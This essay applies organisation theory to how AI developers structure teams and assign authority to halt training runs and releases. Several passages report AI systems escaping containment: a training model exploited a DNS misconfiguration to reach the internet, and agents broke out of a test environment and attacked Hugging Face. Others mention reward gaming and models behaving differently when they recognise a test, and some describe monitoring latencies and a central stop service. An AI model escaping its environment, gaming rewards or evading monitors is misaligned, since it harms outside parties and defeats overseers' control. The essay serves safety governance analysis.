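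*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) cites a study by Owen which found that performance on two well-known collections of tests follows an S-shaped curve and can be predicted. This may be compatible with less optimistic findings, since an average over many tasks is plausibly smoother than the results for each one. But a developer that wants to know whether its next model will help someone make a weapon needs a prediction about a specific ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes extrapolating performance on tasks as a challenge, even with carefully chosen measures.

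Lourie, Cho and colleagues report evidence that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when their designs differ. A developer can therefore learn about one model by testing another with the same training data and loss. This helps least with a new frontier model, which may reach a lower loss than any earlier model.

A pretraining team can set a target loss in advance and check progress against it every day, but it can't reliably list what the finished model will be able to do. In March and Simon's terms, the team can coordinate much of the run by plan, but it needs feedback to coordinate with the people who test the model.

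### How much is at stake in one run

Most of an AI developer's spending on computing for research and development appears to go to work other than the final training runs for released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, with only 9.6% going to final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Each figure covers all of a company's final runs in the period, so a single run took less.

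The estimates have wide margins of error, and the share may have changed because OpenAI has grown so much since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned spending on all computing in 2026 at about $50 billion.

Most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. This fits the view that the work is hard to analyse, because developers who could work out results in advance would need fewer trials.

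Still, a final training run can occupy a large block of chips for months, and Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. A team that learns by trial wants many attempts but gets very few at full scale.

For GPT-4.5, OpenAI did as much of the testing as possible beforehand. According to Timewell, a company whose blog summarised the same OpenAI discussion, OpenAI began large "derisking" runs about a year ahead. Staff started from GPT-4's configuration and added new elements one at a time, because an improvement in a small model can vanish or reverse in a large one. Perrow's two properties don't cover how serious an error would be, and a serious error is a good reason to plan heavily even where the work is poorly understood.

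### Is pretraining craft or non-routine work?

Perrow recommends different structures for craft and non-routine work, so it matters how many exceptions pretraining really has.

There is a good case for calling AI developers' work a craft. Developers usually start from a recipe that has already worked. Weights & Biases reports that by the end of the GPT-4.5 project, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people. Lourie, Hu and Cho observe that neural networks used to be notoriously difficult to train, but that training them later became "routine and reliable".

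Larger models may also train well with a wider range of settings. In experiments by Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 7.9% of the combinations of settings gave close to the best loss for models with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. Commercial models are far larger than either, so this evidence is only suggestive.

If pretraining is a craft, the people running it are like Perrow's glassmakers, and have a feel for what to try when a loss curve looks wrong. In that case, the training team should have most of the discretion and won't need to consult other groups much.

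The objection to this is that a recipe was made for the last model, and leading developers are always trying to train the next one. The reference page *GPT-4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and hardware setup as GPT-4. Timewell reports that the infrastructure team normally starts a run far from where it expected to be. A smooth loss curve only means that the loss had few exceptions. The model may still have gained an ability that nobody forecast, which is what Anthropic was describing when it wrote that large models show "sudden, unpredictable changes".

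Each description seems right about different work. Retraining a known model is craft and may be becoming routine. Training a new, larger model is non-routine at the start, when staff choose what to change, and at the end, when they find out what they have made, even if the weeks of work in between are fairly predictable.

For a new model, the training team should share decisions with the people who understand its data, architecture and evaluation. If the work is really craft and this is a mistake, the company loses time in unnecessary meetings. If the team keeps decisions to itself when it should share them, the evaluators may learn about an important change only after the run, when it is expensive to undo. The first mistake looks much less harmful. A developer could also check its records to see how often the team departed from its plan in recent runs and how many test results fell outside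 its forecasts.

### Character, evaluation and the judgement before release

Reinforcement learning has no scaling law as general as the one for loss. When developers reward a model for correct answers in mathematics, they have a clear measure of success, although the model may learn to earn the reward in an unwanted way. Shaping a model's character is harder because people disagree about how warm or blunt it should be, and the effects of rewarding one style can spread to other settings, as happened when OpenAI rewarded a nerdy style.

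Small experiments also help less here. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples were Constitutional AI, which trains a model with a written list of principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other. If that's right, a team shaping a model's character can't learn everything it needs from small models first, as a pretraining team tries to. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, because it was explaining why a company concerned with safety should build large models. But the argument is plausible, since we can't learn much about how models follow a principle by testing one that isn't capable of following it.

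Running an established test is the routine part of evaluation, because the questions and scoring are fixed. It also suits strict written rules, since small choices can change the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two sets of experiments that both used CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. In one, performance rose and fell as models improved, and in the other it followed a clean trend. The experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. If each team at a developer picks its own settings, the company may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

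Designing a test for an ability that no model has yet shown is poorly understood, and so is interpreting a strange result. When a model fails a dangerous task, an evaluator has to work out whether it lacks the ability, misunderstood the instructions or behaved differently because it recognised the test. Evaluators often have no agreed method for telling these explanations apart.

The judgement about whether a model is safe to release depends on these evaluations, so it can't be better understood than they are. Staff can use a checklist to confirm that every test took place, but not to work out how much risk remains in untested cases.

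### Why different teams need different structures

If these placements are roughly right, no single structure will suit the whole company. The companies that Lawrence and Lorsch compared in 1967 faced this problem to different degrees. Technology changed quickly in plastics, the container business was stable, and food fell in between.

Lawrence and Lorsch used *differentiation* to mean how much a company's departments differed in their formality and in their managers' goals, time horizons and relative attention to tasks and relationships. *Integration* was the quality of collaboration between departments that had to work together. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast by organisation scholars, they found that a company performed well when it had the differentiation and integration its environment required.

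Specialisation makes coordination harder. A researcher who plans years ahead and a salesperson who plans weeks ahead will find it harder to agree than two researchers would. The plastics companies needed people or teams to resolve such conflicts, but in the stable container business the more successful company could coordinate mainly through its ordinary hierarchy. The study covered too few companies to establish that these arrangements caused the success, but the trade-off between specialisation and coordination is hard to avoid.

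AI developers seem to need a lot of differentiation between their teams. French-Owen writes that OpenAI's research, applied and sales teams work on very different time horizons. Security also needs more formal procedures than research, because an informal exception that saves a researcher an hour may give an attacker a way in.

Kinds of safety work can also differ sharply. In 2023, Anthropic divided its research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, alignment capabilities research develops methods for making them helpful, honest and harmless, and alignment science investigates whether those methods really work. Anthropic compared the people who develop safety methods to a "blue team" and those who look for the methods' limits to a "red team". A red team that came to share the blue team's hopes for a method would be less useful.

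An evaluator may get a result she can't explain two days before a launch that the product team has promised customers. The product manager wants to know how long it will take to resolve, but the evaluator can't estimate that because she doesn't yet know what kind of problem it is. Both are doing their jobs properly. The company needs someone who understands both kinds of work and has enough standing to settle the conflict, and it will need that person more often as its teams grow more specialised.

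A developer could avoid some of this effort by making its teams more alike, but some teams would then work badly. Security staff working like researchers would try out access rules to see what happened, while scientists following security's procedures would need approval for every small experiment.

Another option is to mix specialists in one team. According to the newsletter Engineering Leadership, OpenAI's Codex team includes both researchers and the engineers who build the product. Mixing specialists makes coordination easier, but it can also reduce useful differences in how they work. A researcher will probably benefit from adopting some of a product team's urgency, but an evaluator who does the same may start to treat an unexplained result as a delay rather than something to investigate.

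### How developers describe their own organisation

French-Owen describes OpenAI as "incredibly bottoms-up", especially in research. When he joined in May 2024 and asked about the next quarter's plan, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though the company had one by the time he left. The leader of the Codex team advised him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex existed before the company chose to launch one.

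This is much like the structure Perrow recommended for non-routine work, including the active role for top management that people tend to forget. French-Owen says that executives were closely involved in daily discussions and that OpenAI could change direction quickly and then commit everything to the new course. He also considers good research managers extremely valuable because they connect scattered projects and combine them in a larger training run, which is what Lawrence and Lorsch call integration.

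This freedom had drawbacks. Whichever team did the work usually made the decision, so French-Owen came across about half a dozen separate software libraries for jobs such as managing queues. Duplicated software is mostly a nuisance, but he also writes, more worryingly, that a problem researchers consider boring or solved "probably won't get worked on". Repeating an old safety test on every new model is that kind of work, so a developer that lets researchers follow their interests may need to assign such tasks explicitly.

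His account is partial, as he says. He was an engineer on product teams for about a year, and he left on good terms, grateful to his colleagues. OpenAI grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in that year, so even an accurate description would soon have been out of date. His best example of the culture is the launch of Codex, which about 17 people built in seven weeks. We expect to hear less about projects that a few people started without permission and that failed.

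Anthropic's founders explained in official statements how they categorised research and why they were willing to change their plans, but statements of principle don't show who wins when two teams disagree.

Reorganisations at other developers offer some evidence of what their leaders thought was wrong. Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in 2023 and moved its Gemini app team into the combined unit the following year, putting research and a major product under one head. In August 2025, Meta divided its AI staff into four groups, covering its most advanced models, longer-term research, products and infrastructure. Apparently Google's leaders wanted more integration and Meta's wanted a clearer division of labour, but both companies were also trying to catch up with competitors and may simply have wanted different people in charge.

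## Who should be able to stop a training run or a release?

An evaluator who finds an unexplained result two days before a launch needs to know who can delay it. A *decision right* is the recognised authority to make a particular decision. The right to stop a training run or release is awkward to assign because people need it most when time is short and they disagree about whether anything is wrong.

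### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow returned to technology and structure in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His earlier classification was about solving problems efficiently, but in this book he asked which structure could prevent a catastrophe, and concluded that for some technologies no structure could.

He sorted technologies by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a system with *linear* interactions, a failure affects the next step in a way that operators expect and can see. In a system with *complex* interactions, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned. *Coupling* is tight when steps follow each other so fast or so rigidly that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene, and loose when there is slack to pause or improvise.

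At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Other readings led them to think the reactor held too much water, so they cut the emergency cooling it needed.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Central command works (dams, railways) | Needs central command and local discretion at once (nuclear plants, chemical plants) |
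| **Loose coupling** | Either works (most manufacturing, the post office) | Local discretion works (universities, research and development firms) |

When failures combine in unforeseen ways, operators need freedom to investigate because no instructions cover that combination. But a tightly coupled system leaves no time to investigate, so everyone has to carry out a response chosen in advance. Operators of a nuclear plant have to do both at once. Perrow thought that no organisation could make this possible, so he recommended giving up nuclear power rather than reorganising it.

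Perrow classed research and development firms among the organisations where local discretion is enough. AI developers would have belonged there when a strange result stayed on a researcher's screen. Whether they still do depends on how quickly a fault in a model can now cause harm.

### Organisations that seemed to escape the dilemma

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. All had run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, and the researchers called them *high-reliability organisations*.

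They argued, against Perrow, that one organisation can have several structures and switch between them. La Porte and Paula Consolini described the switch in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). In quiet periods, people follow the ordinary hierarchy and written procedures. When the pace picks up, authority passes to whoever has the relevant skill, whatever their rank. For example, colleagues gather behind a busy air traffic controller and watch for conflicts between aircraft that she may have missed. In emergencies they have planned for, people take up rehearsed roles.

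Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's flight deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior, and had a duty to do so if they saw danger. Officers might criticise the sailor's judgement afterwards, but they did not punish a mistaken stop.

Sailors still did not set their own goals. The psychologist Karl Weick argued in 1987 that such organisations centralise first and decentralise afterwards. Long training gives everyone the same assumptions about what matters, so leaders can then trust people to act alone.

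The researchers chose these organisations because of their good records, so the studies can't show how many others had the same habits and failed. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times, while developers rarely repeat anything so exactly.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal and found a long series of close calls in the archives, even though the arsenal had never had an accidental detonation and so looked like a success for the Berkeley view. One night in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sent pilots to their nuclear-armed interceptors, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

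An added safety device had thus created a new way for a disaster to happen. Sagan also found that the organisations learned poorly from such episodes, because people who expected blame had reason to keep quiet and commanders could describe each near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. The right to stop a training run or a release is of limited use if the people who hold it never hear about earlier occasions when it was needed.

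Nancy Leveson and three colleagues made a different objection in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They argued that reliability and safety are different properties, because parts that each do their job can still cause an accident in combination. They also doubted that the Berkeley cases met Perrow's conditions. Air traffic control, for instance, keeps aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a controller's mistake. Local authority is fairly safe where designers have separated local decisions in this way, but much less safe where decisions interact.

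Decisions made by separate teams at an AI developer could easily interact. One team might relax a network restriction to meet a deadline while another restarts a test that relies on that restriction, and each decision could look sensible to the people who made it. Leveson and her colleagues would want someone who can see the whole system to set limits that neither team can change alone.

Still, the carrier rule may apply to AI development better than the rest of the Berkeley findings, because it concerns stopping. Waving off a landing is usually safe, whereas stopping the wrong thing in a reactor can cause an accident, as it did when the operators cut the cooling water. Halting a training run is more like waving off a landing, because staff can keep a saved copy of the model and carry on later. The person who halts it therefore doesn't need to have diagnosed the problem correctly. Stopping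 is less safe when hospitals or other customers depend on a service, or when a model is halfway through changing a live system.

### How much time is there to step in?

Pretraining is loosely coupled for safety purposes, because the model takes no actions during it. If staff spend a day arguing about a strange loss curve, they may waste a day of very expensive computing, but the model harms nobody in the meantime.

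Coupling tightens when a model can run code or use other tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation, because the model is acting while the company is still learning how it behaves. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case from September 2026. A model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

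Eighteen minutes is quick for a company, but a model can do a lot in that time. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, says the attack involved more than 17,000 actions in a weekend, or several a minute.

Yet speed was only part of the problem. Business Today also reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its newer monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. So people could have stopped the attack if someone had been watching and had felt free to act. OpenAI knew what it was looking for in this test, and a new kind of escape might take longer to spot. But the result suggests that developers partly choose how tight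 the coupling is, through how closely they watch and how long they take to decide.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop research jobs. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central service, the Control Room, that gives every research job its own identifier. Before a model produces output, the software that runs it checks that the service still permits the job. Once someone stops the job, the service withdraws permission, and output ends within 35 seconds because the software stores permissions only for a short time. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models cannot produce output until it recovers. Another model, which monitors the training, can also trigger a stop.

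This resembles the rehearsed, centrally controlled response that Perrow recommended for tightly coupled systems. It avoids part of his dilemma because local investigation happens after the stop, although the monitor still has to detect that something is wrong.

Internal use is harder to contain. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal infrastructure. Stopping the model in 35 seconds won't retrieve data it has already sent out.

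A release is slow by comparison, since a company can take weeks over it, but it may be impossible to undo. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but if it publishes the weights, anyone may keep a copy. Perrow's table does not treat irreversibility separately, but it matters here. When a fault develops quickly in a process that can safely pause, many people should be able to stop it. When a release is irreversible, there is a reason to require deliberation first, and there is time for it.

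### Who decides at each developer?

Most leading developers have published at least an outline of who can make which decisions, usually in a frontier safety framework. The table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and on policies that other developers had in force in 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Developers revise these documents often, so later versions may assign these powers differently.

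| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Left unclear in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, and its Safety and Security Committee | Exact scope of the committee's powers |
| Anthropic | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, under its general powers | What happens if the two deciders disagree |
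| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An "appropriate" governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council | Not stated | Which body takes which decision |
| Meta | Internal and outside experts | "Senior-level decision-makers" | Not stated | Who these people are |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Not stated | Who the delegates are |
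| xAI | "Risk owners" handle particular risks | Not stated | Not stated | Who approves a release |

OpenAI's arrangement is the best documented. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends deploying the model, testing it further or adding protection. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair for one-year terms. It can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

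Within the company, then, the experts have a strong claim to be heard but no veto, and only the board can check the chief executive. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes much the same division in the first version of the framework, where leadership makes decisions and the board can veto them.

The board's role has since become more specific. In 2024 OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight body led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. The Decoder reported that the committee could delay releases until it was satisfied about safety. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that, early in its work, the committee reviewed the safety assessment for the model o1.

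Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it can require safety measures, including halting a release. In safety and security decisions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Not For Private Gain lists several reasons to doubt that the committee can fully use these powers. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has dedicated staff. OpenAI has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, or the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. When the group wrote in September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company it oversees. The group campaigned against the restructuring and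 is hardly neutral, but OpenAI could answer most of these points by publishing the definition and the resolution.

The committee did gain expertise that month. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

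OpenAI's newer documents are vaguer about who decides. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight for EU purposes and refers readers to the older framework for details of deployment decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It doesn't name the reviewer, so it is unclear who has the right to decide, though it adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and the committee may oversee them.

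Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company.

The Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but that gives it no vote on a release. If the trustees objected to one, they could ask the board to act or, more slowly, choose different directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not say how large that majority must be when it described the arrangement in 2023.

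Outsiders cannot tell from the other four developers' policies who could stop the person at the top. This matters most at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive and board chair, controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who overruled him.

These policies also deal mainly with thresholds and releases, and give much less guidance on whether an engineer on a night shift may halt a run that looks wrong.

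### What happened when people used their authority

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Their legal position was strong because a nonprofit board controlled the company and investors could not vote it out. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

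It is doubtful that this was a failed safety check, though people often cite it as one. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode does show how much formal authority depends on cooperation. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for someone else, and they gave the staff little explanation that might have persuaded them.

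Delaying one model is much less demanding for everybody. Kolter testified in a 2026 court case that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. This is evidence that the committee's authority works, though Not For Private Gain points out that we don't know when or why the committee used it. If the two requests led only to short delays of minor models, they tested that authority much less than a long delay of a flagship model would.

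Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The company was responding to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its Astra model might have crossed the highest threshold for dangerous cyber ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed it.

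After the DNS breach of 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

Later that September OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to the company's own researchers and quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In November OpenAI still named Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

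A large AI developer can therefore stop expensive work despite commercial competition, which some people had doubted. OpenAI announced each decision as the company's own, and it is unclear from the public accounts who made it or whether anyone senior had argued against it.

The timing also makes it hard to tell how well internal checks work. The August and September pauses both followed breaches, and the GPT-6.1 delay came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Jain's explanation may be entirely right, but outside pressure could have led to the same decision.

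The rule for smaller stops did change. On 27 June, before the July attack, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Under the new rule, as Help Net Security describes it, the relevant teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation is false. This shifts the burden of proof from the engineer who wants to stop to the colleague who wants to continue.

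The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI guidelines that recommend alerts that page someone on call and automatically pause the training run.

Staff also need to believe that objecting is safe. The carrier rule works because sailors have seen that nobody suffers for a mistaken stop. Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές*, which relays a CNBC report, covers the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers who had publicly called for a slower pace or warned of risks. In a letter to board members and the company's safety committees, they asked OpenAI to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising concerns, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Even if OpenAI is right, some of the remaining staff may conclude that objecting is unsafe.

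### One accountable decider or several vetoes?

Letting one person decide whether to stop a training run or a release has clear advantages. The decision means weighing an uncertain risk against the drawbacks of delay, and a chief executive can see more of the company than an evaluator can. One person can also act quickly. If the decision turns out badly, the board knows whom to question, whereas if five people signed off, each can say they relied on the other four.

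The person with the widest view also has the strongest reasons to go ahead. A chief executive is responsible for revenue and the company's competitive position, and hears about risks through summaries. If he also appoints his advisers, as at OpenAI, they may learn which recommendations he welcomes. When others can also veto a release, several people would have to misjudge a dangerous one for it to go ahead.

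A simple calculation shows what vetoes can and can't do. Suppose each of three reviewers would wrongly approve a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly block a safe one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and any of them can block a release, they all approve a dangerous model with probability

0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%,

and at least one of them blocks a safe model with probability

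1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%.

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Each extra veto stops more of the dangerous models but also delays more of the safe ones. Whether to add one depends on how much worse a harmful release is than a needless delay. A 27% chance of needless delay may be acceptable for a model that could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, but it would be far too high for a small update to a chatbot.

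Independence is a stronger assumption than it looks. The reviewers at an AI developer mostly read the same test results. Suppose those tests miss the danger in 15% of dangerous models, and everyone then approves. The chance of a wrong approval becomes

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.008 ≈ 0.157,

or about 16%, and almost all of that comes from the shared evidence. A fourth reviewer would hardly reduce it. Sagan's warning about redundancy makes matters worse, since each reviewer may take less care in the belief that the others are checking. A developer would gain more from a reviewer who runs different tests than from another signature.

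The two positions conflict less if we separate stopping from restarting. A company can let many people halt a run, because a mistaken halt usually does little harm and can be reversed, but reserve the decision to resume for one named person who has to give reasons. For an irreversible release, it could require agreement from a few people who have different evidence and report to different managers, while still holding one person accountable for the final approval.

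This wouldn't remove the pressure to continue. If engineers halt the largest run every week, somebody will eventually require stronger grounds for halting it. And when stopping would put the developer months behind its competitors, as pausing the whole frontier programme could, its most senior leaders will make the decision regardless of the policy.

### How to test a claim to authority

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer a way to check such arrangements from outside. They define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome, and to answer for failing to do so. A power to warn or recommend doesn't qualify. They want every developer to answer in public who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, and they accept an answer only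 if it contains four things:

- an identifiable person who owns the decision, since a committee or a job title is not enough
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

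OpenAI's published arrangements pass in part. The chief executive is an identifiable owner, but his "delegate" isn't. The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, though OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. Some numbers are available, including the committee's two formal delays and the Control Room's 35 seconds. The pauses show that OpenAI can stop. Nobody outside the company knows how many decisions changed because someone objected, before a stop became necessary, which is the figure Rosenbacke and colleagues consider most informative.

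A policy that leaves releases to "senior-level decision-makers" fails on the first item because it doesn't name a person. Anthropic's policy passes on that item because its officer is named, but a record listing only his approvals would not show whether he had ever refused approval.

The test has weaknesses. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they stand to benefit if more decisions are recorded. The authors support their proposals with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, but they chose these as illustrations, so the list can't show how often such mechanisms work. Naming individuals may also encourage them to choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards. The authors acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to judge a decision by the evidence available when it was made.

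The number of stops is also hard to interpret, because many stops may mean that people are vigilant or that earlier work was careless. Having the power to stop something doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

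Before an emergency arises, a developer can test whether its rules for stopping a run work. It could ask the evaluator on call to halt a large run on an ordinary night, with an outsider watching, and see how long it takes and whether a manager tries to talk her out of it. OpenAI planned regular safety drills in 2023. In 2025 it gave them lower priority and turned to continuous red-teaming, in which people or models attack its safeguards. Red-teaming can show whether those safeguards work, but a drill is a better test of whether an employee will use her authority when her boss wants the run to continue.

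## How much can written rules and thresholds do?

An evaluator with the right to halt a run still has to decide when a result is bad enough to justify it. Developers write frontier safety frameworks to settle that before anyone is waiting for a launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would halt development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, so it has a stake in the idea, but its comparison relies heavily on quotations from the policies.

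### From a named danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 follows the usual steps. For cyberattacks they look like this:

1. OpenAI names a danger and says how large it has to be. It counts a risk as severe if, for example, a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
2. It sets capability thresholds, in the form of tiers. A model reaches the highest cyber tier if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.
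3. Staff test the model on tasks that stand in for the danger. They choose in advance the scores that would suggest that the model has reached a new tier.
4. The company adds safeguards to match the risk, such as monitoring and human review of suspicious use.
5. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and records why, along with the conditions under which those reasons might stop applying.

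Staff still need judgement to interpret the scores. A model that fails easy hacking exercises is unlikely to be able to break into a power grid, but one that solves hard exercises may or may not be able to. OpenAI accepts that some of its tests can help rule out a capability, but that a high score doesn't establish that the model has it. Staff therefore also consult experts, ask human red teams to probe the model and consider how sound the tests were. Their finding reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The last step leaves even more to judgement, because OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable risk.

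OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Somebody still has to judge what counts as ruling it out, but this approach puts the burden of proof on the people who want fewer safeguards. Otherwise, a worried evaluator would have to prove a danger that nobody has seen. The drawback is that the company will sometimes restrict a harmless model. OpenAI also describes the approach as a precaution it has taken, and doesn't promise to take it every time.

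A developer could leave less to judgement by using numerical thresholds. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on benchmark scores, whereas Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative thresholds because people's understanding of these risks is still developing. A number is harder to dispute when a decision has to be made. But if nobody knows how a score of 60% on a biology test relates to the ability to make a weapon, a strict 60% threshold still depends on guesswork, which happens when the threshold is set instead of when it is applied.

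The rules are also least developed for the least familiar dangers. OpenAI has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, and it calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

### What 300 clean test runs can establish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model deletes files that it has no permission to touch. She runs 300 independent tests and it never does so. If the true chance per run is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

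(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

If customers use the model 100,000 times a day, her tests are compatible with up to about 1,000 such deletions a day. The true number may well be zero, but the tests can't show that. As a rough rule, n runs without a deletion put an upper bound of 3/n on the deletion rate, so she would need about 300,000 such runs to lower the limit to one deletion a day.

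An engineer can often do better because she has a second source of evidence. For example, she can read a program and establish that it contains no instruction to delete files. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws the same contrast with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

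Developers of learned systems mostly lack this second source, though they can recover some of it by building restrictions around the model. A model without write access to a folder can't delete the files there, however it behaves. Such restrictions work less well as customers ask models to do more, because a model that manages someone's files needs access to them.

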